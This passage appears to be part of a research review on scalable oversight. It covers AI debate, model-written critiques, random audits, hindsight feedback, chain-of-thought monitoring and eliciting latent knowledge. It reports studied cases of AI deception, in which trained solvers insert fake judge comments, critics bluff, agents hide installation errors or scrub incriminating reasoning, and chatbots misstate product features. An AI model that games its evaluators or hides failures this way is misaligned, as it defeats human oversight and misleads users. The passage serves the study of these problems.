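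AI judges did not consistently benefit from reading the same kind of debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had more opportunities to talk them out of a correct belief than into one. Developers who would replace human judges with cheaper models still have reason to be cautious.

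The adversarial format may be part of why weak judges struggle with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the joint procedure than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse.

### Training with debate

None of those experiments with people trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so they don't show what the AI would learn to do. Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on difficult mathematics problems. They trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model played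 both the solver and a critic that wrote a short attack on the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, it was inserting fake comments from the judge into about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

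With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the small difference in peaks, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The solver also did not impersonate the judge in the late stages of debate training.

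Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned points only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote at such length that it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

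A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a worse result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model had largely mastered its easier problems before training began. It is unclear from the two studies how much care a developer would need to take to get the better result. Both studies also concern mathematics, where a clear right answer exists.

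### What the AI is rewarded for

Debate still rewards an AI for convincing the judge. As in RLHF, training maximises apparent return, the return as the judge estimates it, but in debate the judge hears from an informed opponent before making that estimate. This removes the incentive to deceive only if the opponent exposes deception often enough and the judge believes the opponent.

To test the judge's side of this, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it made slow progress when it had to persuade the judge of the true verdict. So an opponent can know about a flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it.

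Judges also respond to how an argument is presented. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. In most of these debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or repeated emphasis on its opening facts. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No single technique had a significant effect.

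The figure probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's words unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Training would give an opponent a reason to point out such tricks, but also a reason to use them. If groundless attacks often succeed, an honest agent also loses reward and might spend effort defending itself, like the installer that produces unwanted logs to satisfy a suspicious user.

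A correct verdict doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debate in which one agent reports a long series of probabilities and the judge checks one of them if the opponent objects. The agent can shift each number by less than the check would detect. It still wins with the correct answer, but it can use the pattern in its numbers to convey information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent arguing in ordinary language can similarly choose which true statements to make. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which limits this freedom but gives the judge more to check.

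### What debate costs

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy. To keep training stable with two players, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch of examples trained the solver, and every solution also required a critique and a longer text for the judge to read. The solver and critic may have interfered with each other's learning because they shared one network, but separate networks would have doubled the memory needed. The critic had to learn alongside the solver because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

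Debate also takes a lot of human judges' time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes each. OpenAI taught a robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour in total. At 11 minutes each, they would take about 165 hours. Combining several people's votes, as Carro and colleagues did, multiplies that time. Training an agent that acts in the world adds more, because Irving and colleagues' scheme calls for a separate debate about each action. They suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and using it for most debates. This saves human time, but the debaters can then win by exploiting the model's mistakes.

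## AI critics, spot checks and delayed feedback

Much of the effort in debate goes into the contest itself, and other methods can show evaluators what they missed with less effort. A second model can write one critique, a person can check some cases in full, or the evaluator can wait to see how things turn out before giving a score. The evaluator can also read the reasoning the AI wrote before answering.

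### A single critique

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues compared full debate with a shorter procedure. In the shorter procedure, a strong model answered a question, the same model in a separate role as critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles.

The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the model defends its own answer. The judge's macro-F1 score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

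| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, answer only | Judge did its own checking, with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 67% | 16% |
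| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61% | 25% |

The last two columns come from a review of verdicts the judges got right. Where debate helped, the whole gain came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who read only that statement agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge had to treat the critique as a claim to check. A good critique of a program might name an input on which the program fails, which the judge can trace through the code. The two unsuccessful judges mostly summarised the critique and did less checking of their own than when they had no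 critic.

A model's critiques may not help a judge even when checking an answer is easier for the model than producing one. Every strong model in the study was better at checking than at solving, including the two whose critiques were useless to their judges.

The gains came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the successful pairings, while their rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches the AI to produce more of them. But the judges' scores were also within 3 points of the critic's own. In effect, the judges took on both the critic's accuracy and its errors, which were mostly endorsements of wrong answers.

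Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions held or failed together, the study can't show how much each one matters. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. More seriously, nobody trained the author to get past the critic. When Kenton and colleagues did train a solver, their preliminary runs with a fixed critic went no better than runs without one. A single critique may be enough to grade a finished answer but still fail against a model that is learning what the critic misses.

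### Training the critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether the critic or the writer gains more as models grow.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Because CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, it could have learned to write reviews that merely sound perceptive. OpenAI's procedure included an unusual safeguard against this.

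1. A contractor took code written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs difficult.
3. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score highly.

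Contractors had put at least one serious flaw into the code themselves, so a critique that missed it could not easily impress them. When McAleese and colleagues used unaltered code instead, raters agreed less with one another and the resulting critics were worse.

Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases where the errors were ChatGPT's own. The model also caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could do better, but these contractors were the ones whose reviews OpenAI used in practice. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless.

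CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and a rater who knows about one bug can't infer from it whether the other complaints in a critique are real. Longer critiques included more real problems and more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

The critics were also tested only on bugs that people had inserted or mistakes that a person had already noticed. These tests don't show how a critic would handle flaws that a model learns to write because evaluators overlook them. A critic that catches planted bugs may miss such flaws, as Wen and colleagues' probe did.

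Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the human raters in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* and rewarded a critic according to how well a fixed model corrected code after reading the critique. Repeated rounds of critique and revision improved results on programming benchmarks by up to 106.1% in relative terms. Invented bugs are unlikely to help the model correct the code, so the critic has less reason to invent them. But this method requires a way to measure whether the correction worked, and a developer could use the same measure to directly reward the model that writes the code.

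A critic that helps an author revise can be weaker than one that informs a judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from an American mathematics competition criticised the work of one that solved 71.67%. After revision, the stronger model solved 75%, a gain equivalent to two problems in 60. A strong author can ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a weak judge can, which is why Elasky and colleagues' conditions are stricter.

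### When evaluators lean on a poor critic

For some kinds of work, there may be no critic clearly better than the judge. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test in which models compared two designs for a machine-learning experiment, identical except for one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. They favoured designs that were specific, conventional and open about procedure, even when those details contained the flaw. *Tampered ML* describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses and come without a sound version for comparison. An AI trained on such a critic's approval could learn to supply the kinds of details the critic favours.

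People also defer to AI assistance when they shouldn't. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant helped people to rate sentences. Among the cases on which the model was least confident, people who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people who had no help when the assistant was wrong. The paper notes that earlier research on how people use computers had found the same over-reliance. A critic that points to a suspicious line and leaves the verdict to the evaluator might reduce the problem, but the evaluator would also lose some of the critic's knowledge.

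Critics can also work after training. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes another model, the warden, that advises a user during a conversation with an AI that may be trying to manipulate them. This could protect the user, but it doesn't change the AI's incentive unless the warden's findings affect the AI's reward.

### How many cases would someone have to check?

A spot check gives the evaluator the full record of some cases and the usual partial view of the rest. The calculation below extends Lang and colleagues' installer example to show how often spot checks would have to happen. It is not one of their results.

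Suppose the user audits a randomly chosen fraction q of runs, and the agent can't tell which. The user scores each run instead of comparing two. Their beliefs about quiet logs stay fixed. They already dislike a hidden failure by 1 point, and they add no further penalty. The chance of success and the user's suspicion are both 50%, as before.

These audits affect the agent's score in the same way as a debate opponent who exposes a fraction q of hidden failures. A hidden failure is again worth −2 − 3q on average, so the apparent value of hiding errors is

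0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2 − 3q) = 4.5 − 1.5q.

Honest logging is worth 3.5, so the threshold is again two thirds. Checking a tenth of the runs lowers the value of hiding only from 4.5 to 4.35.

The threshold is so high because an audit only corrects the user's mistake. Compared with showing an error, hiding it loses the agent 1 point if an audit reveals it and gains 2 points if there is no audit. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

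| Change to the example | Share of runs the user must audit |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| User assumes that unaudited quiet logs hide nothing | 83% |
| User is 80% sure that a quiet log hides a failure | 17% |
| User dislikes a hidden failure by 3 points instead of 1 | 25% |
| User deducts a further 17 points for each hidden failure they find | 10% |

Extra punishment is the deterrent that takes the fewest resources, because a larger penalty reduces the share of cases that must be audited. But it works well only if the audits are accurate. If the penalty is many times larger than the actual harm, a few false accusations could lead an agent to avoid quiet logs altogether, even when it should stop after installing the drivers.

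Unlike general suspicion, audits also clear an agent that has nothing to hide. In the earlier case, where the chance of success was 10% and the user was 90% sure that quiet logs hid failures, auditing a little over 35% of runs is enough to make stopping score higher than any other policy.

The two-thirds figure is only approximate for RLHF based on comparisons. If the user compares a hidden failure with a visible error and chooses according to the usual formula with β = 1, they pick the visible error more than half the time once they audit about 62% of hidden failures. A reward model would also have to fit all the other comparisons, so the exact threshold depends on which pairs the user sees.

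It may be hard to ensure that the agent can't predict audits, as this approach assumes. Williams and colleagues' model learned to recognise the 2% of users who would reward bad behaviour, and a model might also learn which tasks get a full check. An agent can't protect itself from random audits during training by misbehaving less often, because the reward for each hidden failure still depends on the chance that someone checks that run. But rare misbehaviour is harder for a developer to notice in a small sample. The auditor also needs a record that the agent can't alter.

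### Mixing accurate and cheap labels

A developer can get more out of each audit by using the results to train a model that scores the remaining cases from their full records. The developer then has to decide how to divide a budget between a few accurate judgments and many unreliable ones. Lang and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of judgment as an alternative to modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

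*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested it on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a proposed ending fits a short passage. A small model with limited accuracy supplied the cheap labels. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, learned first from these and then from correct labels. Each correct label cost 1 unit of an imaginary currency, and each cheap one cost 0.1. The table gives the method's best accuracy at each budget.

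| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, because a handful of correct ones taught the model too little. Buying only correct labels worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At a budget of 257, nine out of ten labels were cheap, so at these prices about half the money went to each kind.

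Putting two example questions in the model's prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65. Using the correct labels on cases where the model's confidence was low after the first stage raised it from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, although the margins of error overlap. Larger models needed fewer labels. Between 256 and 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's ability to answer a set of exam questions, but not reliably enough for the 8B version.

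These results are encouraging about the cost of accurate feedback but are weaker evidence about deception. The small model had learned from correct answers, and there was no particular reason for its errors to favor an agent. In the installer example, the cheap labels would all contain the same mistake about hidden failures, and the accurate labels would have to correct it.

Mallen and Belrose's experiments also had no agent trained to raise its score. A classifier that is right 87% of the time may be good enough to sort a fixed set of examples, but reinforcement learning would steer an agent towards the 13% it gets wrong. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning may add difficulties, and that their benchmarks were too unreliable to test methods for reaching accuracy above 99%.

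### Waiting for the consequences

In Yang and colleagues' example, the user did not learn that the database tables were still missing until after restarting the server. The idea behind delayed feedback is that a rating given at that point would have been more accurate than one based on the agent's report.

*RLHS* explains the reasoning with two quantities. The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit the evaluator expects when it ends, based on beliefs the AI has just influenced. The hindsight value is the benefit averaged over outcomes that don't depend on what the AI said about them. The AI can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but to raise the hindsight value it has to improve what the user does next.

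Waiting for real consequences can take months, and letting people suffer from bad advice for the sake of training would be unethical. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore simulates the consequences:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the AI and makes a decision.
2. A separate world model, which can be another language model, predicts what follows from that decision.
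3. The evaluator sees the prediction and then rates the conversation.
4. Training uses these ratings in the same way as ordinary feedback.

The world model must not take the AI's claims as evidence. If it does, the AI can influence the predicted outcome just as it influenced the user. When the world model is kept separate from those claims, its errors may still lead to bad advice, but the AI has no incentive to create them.

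The main experiments used a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot could see a table of their features. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model.

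Under ordinary RLHF, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options met the requirement.

The researchers then took versions of Llama-3-8B trained in each way and tested them on 200 people, who chose products in ten scenarios. They gave one rating before learning whether the product met their requirement and another afterwards, and could then return it.

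| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most troubling for standard RLHF. People liked the two chatbots equally well at the end of the conversation, so their immediate ratings barely showed that one was misleading customers. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, ratings had no significant correlation with the true value of the decision.

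The experiment is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the shop is a favourable case because the simulation could draw on the true table of features and each outcome depended on a single purchase. The researchers say that longer processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so this kind of feedback would not expose a chatbot that talked customers out of good purchases.

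Delayed feedback has very different effects on Lang and colleagues' two examples. In the NumPy example, the user finds out what a quiet log meant as soon as another program needs NumPy. From then on, the user judges each policy accurately and rates default logging highest, whatever they believed beforehand.

Delayed feedback helps less in the CUDA example. The user already knows from a quiet log that CUDA is missing, but not whether the agent hid a failed attempt. Waiting will help only if the failed attempt later causes trouble that the user can trace to it. A simulation could reveal the failure sooner, but only if someone gave the world model the record of what the agent did, and anyone with that record could show it to the user directly.

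### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and an evaluator who reads it may learn things that the result doesn't show. If the installer's reasoning includes a plan to discard error messages, the user can find it by reading a few more lines, which is equivalent to having an audit on every run.

The problem starts when the evaluator's marks depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning. If the reasoning admits to a hidden failure, the evaluator can see that it is worth −5 to the user, but a failure it doesn't mention still looks like −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. Training can therefore push the agent either to stop hiding errors or to keep hiding them and stop writing about it, and the second gets a higher reward. This can happen without the agent intending it, because training reinforces reasoning that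 happens to leave out the incriminating step.

The written reasoning then becomes another part of the log that the agent can shape, and it becomes less useful to anyone else who relies on it, including a developer looking for misbehaviour. How quickly this happens probably depends on how much of a plan the model needs to write down to carry it out. A capable model could redirect an error message without any written preparation, since this takes only a short addition to a command. A deception that takes many steps may be harder to manage without writing it out.

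A developer can instead hide the reasoning from the people and models that assign rewards, and read it only to monitor the AI. This removes the direct reward for leaving things out of the reasoning, but it also deprives the evaluators of useful evidence, so the AI can still raise its marks by deceiving them as before. Training may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the final report, and habits learned in one can spread to the other.

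Unrewarded reasoning isn't always candid either. The models that Williams and colleagues studied usually made excuses in their reasoning instead of admitting what they were doing. A developer who discards every version of a model whose reasoning mentions hidden errors will keep some versions that are honest and some that hide errors without mentioning them.

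## Getting a model to report what it knows: the problem and its limits

Written reasoning shows only part of what a model has worked out. A network that correctly predicts that a program will crash has to compute something about the fault, even if it writes nothing about it. An evaluator who could get that information by asking would depend much less on the log.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that it has taken into account but that people can't see or check. The problem is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

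### The vault

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. The building has a camera and many other sensors and devices, which are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them.

1. A model called the predictor takes in the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look.
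3. A second model learns to predict those judgments.
4. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

One plan might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or show the camera a picture of an untouched room. If the videos look the same, the plans get the same score. Like the installer, the system maximises apparent return.

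More cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want safety to depend on a contest in which people keep adding sensors while their own AI searches for ways around them.

To predict the video after a fake has replaced the diamond, the predictor must account for the swap, so its computation must contain information about it. They therefore add a reporter, which reads that computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for someone to reject the plan, even without understanding how the swap worked.

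### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to use questions that people can answer. A developer could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is easy to see, and have people label what happened. The developer hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart, assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. It can be used to calculate how likely each value of a variable is, given the evidence.

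The direct translator looks up variables in the predictor's net and converts them into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for where the diamond is. The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they lie inside the vault.

The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the two would answer as follows:

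| What happens | What a person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a crude photograph and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, which nobody could label correctly by watching. If such a case got into the training data, people would label it "yes", and the direct translator would be penalised for its correct answer. Training therefore scores the two reporters equally when every label is correct, and favours the simulator when the labels include human mistakes.

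### What an honest reporter would do for RLHF

In the installer example, the user could ask after each run whether the agent had suppressed an error message, then judge the run on both the log and the answer. Suppose again that the chance of success and the user's suspicion are both 50%. If the reporter is a direct translator, the user learns about every hidden failure. Hiding errors then looks worth its true 3 points, less than the 3.5 for honest logging. If the reporter is a human simulator, it reports an even chance of a hidden failure, which the user already believed. Hiding errors still looks worth 4.5 points, so training selects it as before.

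Honest answers, like audits, also clear an agent that has nothing to hide, so a suspicious user would no longer push it into attempts that will probably fail. The developer also would not need to know what the user believes about quiet logs, which Lang and colleagues suggest as a possible advantage of letting the evaluator question the AI. Questions could also resolve cases that even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs cannot. Lang and colleagues ran belief-aware RLHF, with exactly the right beliefs, on four settings of their two software examples. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the installer with both probabilities at 50%, the agent still hid errors.

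A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent redirected its error messages, so the user's choices can't show how much they value each kind of success. Training can assign an enormous value to success with redirected errors and still fit every choice the user made. If an honest reporter showed the user which kind of success had occurred, the user's choices would reveal both values.

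As with written reasoning, the user's marks must not shape the reporter's answers, or training would reward making those answers look good too. Even with a separate reporter, training would steer the agent towards any behaviour that the reporter wrongly describes as harmless.

### Asking the person who did it

Christiano and colleagues searched for a training method by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to defeat it. The breaker does this by describing a possible situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right information. One coherent situation is enough, however unlikely, so the counterexamples show how a method could fail but not how often it would. The researchers set this standard because a method that depends on people outsmarting an AI could fail soon after AI systems become smarter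 than people, leaving little time to find another.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose a hundred software flaws would let someone tamper with the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. The observers check flaws 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong and conclude that the diamond is safe. Training on this example favours a direct translator over a reporter that simulates the observers, because only the direct translator gives the right answer.

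The breaker responds with a more diligent simulator, which uses the same concepts as the observers but checks all hundred flaws. It therefore matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. If the AI then corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands, the diligent simulator has no concept for this attack and reports that the diamond is safe.

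AI assistants could help the operator understand more, and debate is one way to train them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, but they still find that training a network to predict well may take far less computation than training assistants to explain everything the network has learned. For example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If computation is limited, the operator may never understand everything the predictor has learned.

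This objection depends on their requirement that a solution use only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. They set this requirement because a developer who used much more would be at a disadvantage against competitors who did not. A developer willing to use several times as much computation might close more of the gap.

### Making simulation expensive

Other proposals keep the labels as they are and penalise some feature of the reporter. The human simulator has to work through the person's whole picture of the situation to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. A penalty on computation might therefore make training select the translator when both reporters answer equally well.

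Whether a penalty on computation selects the right reporter depends on the size of the predictor. If simulating a person is fairly easy on the training examples, the computation it requires stays the same as the predictor grows, while the computation required for translation can keep rising. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question about a diamond. Beyond some size, simulating the person takes less computation than translating to get the training answers right, so the penalty selects the wrong reporter. A penalty on the reporter's complexity similarly fails because the translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows.

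The penalty on computation is more likely to work, because some inferences are too hard to carry out quickly. If the predictor has already solved such a problem, the translator can read off the result, while the simulator has to redo the computation. The training examples would need to include enough such problems. Encrypted messages, for instance, wouldn't help, because the predictor can't decode them, so neither reporter can give the answer. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than those to their proposals for better labels, and they leave open whether a clever choice of examples could make the penalty work.

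In a follow-up post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, gives one or two counterexamples to each of several proposals by other researchers. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

### When the model's concepts differ from ours

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Lang and colleagues identify the same difficulty as the drawback of questioning the AI instead of modelling the evaluator, though a belief model taken from a foundation model would also need such a mapping.

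Converting points in space into "inside the vault" is easy, but translation gets harder the more the predictor's concepts differ from a person's. A predictor might represent the world as atoms, with no single variable for a diamond, or forecast events from principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which much of what happens inside a network doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

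Fluent language doesn't show that the translation has worked. A model can use the word "diamond" correctly in every conversation by predicting what people say about diamonds, a skill that a human simulator also needs.

For some questions, it isn't even clear what a correct translation would be. Suppose a model represents flu in terms of viruses, while the person questioning it believes in miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, telling the person that there was miasma conveys something true, because the word stands for whatever makes people fall ill when they gather. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the same answer would mislead the person.

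Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside. They ask only for narrow elicitation, which means correct answers to questions that the person already understands and that have a clear answer. They think this might be enough for safety because the most urgent questions are fairly ordinary, such as whether the camera is showing real people or a film of them. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

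The installer is an easy case by this standard, because a programmer can find the answer in the commands. ELK would be most useful where nobody can understand the full record.

### A theorem about training on feedback

In June 2026, the argument about the two reporters became a theorem. It treats training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable: decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, which measure how well it does. For an agent that judges whether code is correct, the diagram has four main variables:

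- Y is the fact in question, in this case whether the code is correct.
- D is the agent's answer.
- E is the evaluator's best guess about Y, based on what the evaluator can observe.
- U is the training reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Developers can reward only what they can observe. When Y is hidden from them, the reward has to depend on E instead.

An answer is truthful if it equals Y, and honest if it is the value of Y that the agent considers most likely. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest decision that isn't truthful, because he lacks information. A referee whose linesmen are always right can do the same if his model of the world is faulty, for example if he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed them.

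If neither problem arises, honesty and truthfulness coincide. More precisely, if the agent's observations are enough to determine Y, then in almost all diagrams the theorem covers, the agent's best guess is always right once its capability passes some level. The proof relies on earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. As the errors in that model shrink, the probability that the agent gives to the true value of Y approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

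This result is encouraging because developers can't look up what an agent believes but can sometimes check whether its answers are true. If they reward true answers, even a poorly informed agent maximizes its expected reward by honestly giving its best guess.

Training a model to report what it knows is hard in cases that developers can't check. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest, because it has to repeat those mistakes even when it knows better. Purely random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

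The impossibility theorem assumes a better evaluator, who makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere. It also assumes that when several agents do equally well in training, the training strategy might produce any of them, for all the developers know. Under these assumptions, the strategy isn't guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

1. Compare two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the true value of Y, and the other for matching E.
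2. The evaluator is always right during training, so both goals reward the same answers there.
3. Consider an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere. In training, it also does perfectly by the first.
4. An indifferent strategy may produce this agent. Given code with a flaw too subtle for the evaluator to notice, the agent will call it correct.

The conclusion follows quickly if one accepts indifference, and it is essentially the 2021 argument about the human simulator. The formal version shows that neither flawless labels nor a highly capable agent removes the problem, and it identifies the assumption that a remedy has to break.

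Known ways of rewarding people for honesty don't solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting their real probabilities, but nobody can calculate the payment until the outcome is known. ELK concerns questions whose answers nobody can check, and the model may no longer be receiving any reward when someone asks them.

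The theorem doesn't rule out every solution. It shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely that is, so a method that nearly always produced an honest agent would be consistent with it. It also doesn't cover training that favours one agent over another for reasons other than their answers. A penalty on computation would do this if it worked, and a method that uses the model's internal activity might too. Better evaluators would also reduce the number of cases in which honest and dishonest agents differ, although guaranteeing an honest agent would require them to make no mistakes.

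Some of the other assumptions make the developer's task easier. The diagram gives the evaluator a correct model of the world, so they make mistakes only when they lack information. The results for capable agents also assume that the agent's answer affects only its reward. This assumption suits a model that labels code, but not one whose users act on its answers. Researchers have only partly extended Richens and Everitt's theorem to cases where answers have other effects.

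The most important simplification is that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and share a language in which each question clearly refers to one of them. This removes the mismatch of concepts, so real cases could be harder than the theorem suggests. But it also makes indifference less plausible. If the agent already has a variable for whether the CUDA installation failed, and it means what the user means by it, reading that variable should take much less work than simulating the user. If training tends even mildly towards simple or fast solutions, it could then favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples require a predictor so large, or so different from a human, that translation takes a lot of work. Experiments are needed to find out how close today's models are to that point.

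## Methods tested for drawing out what a model knows

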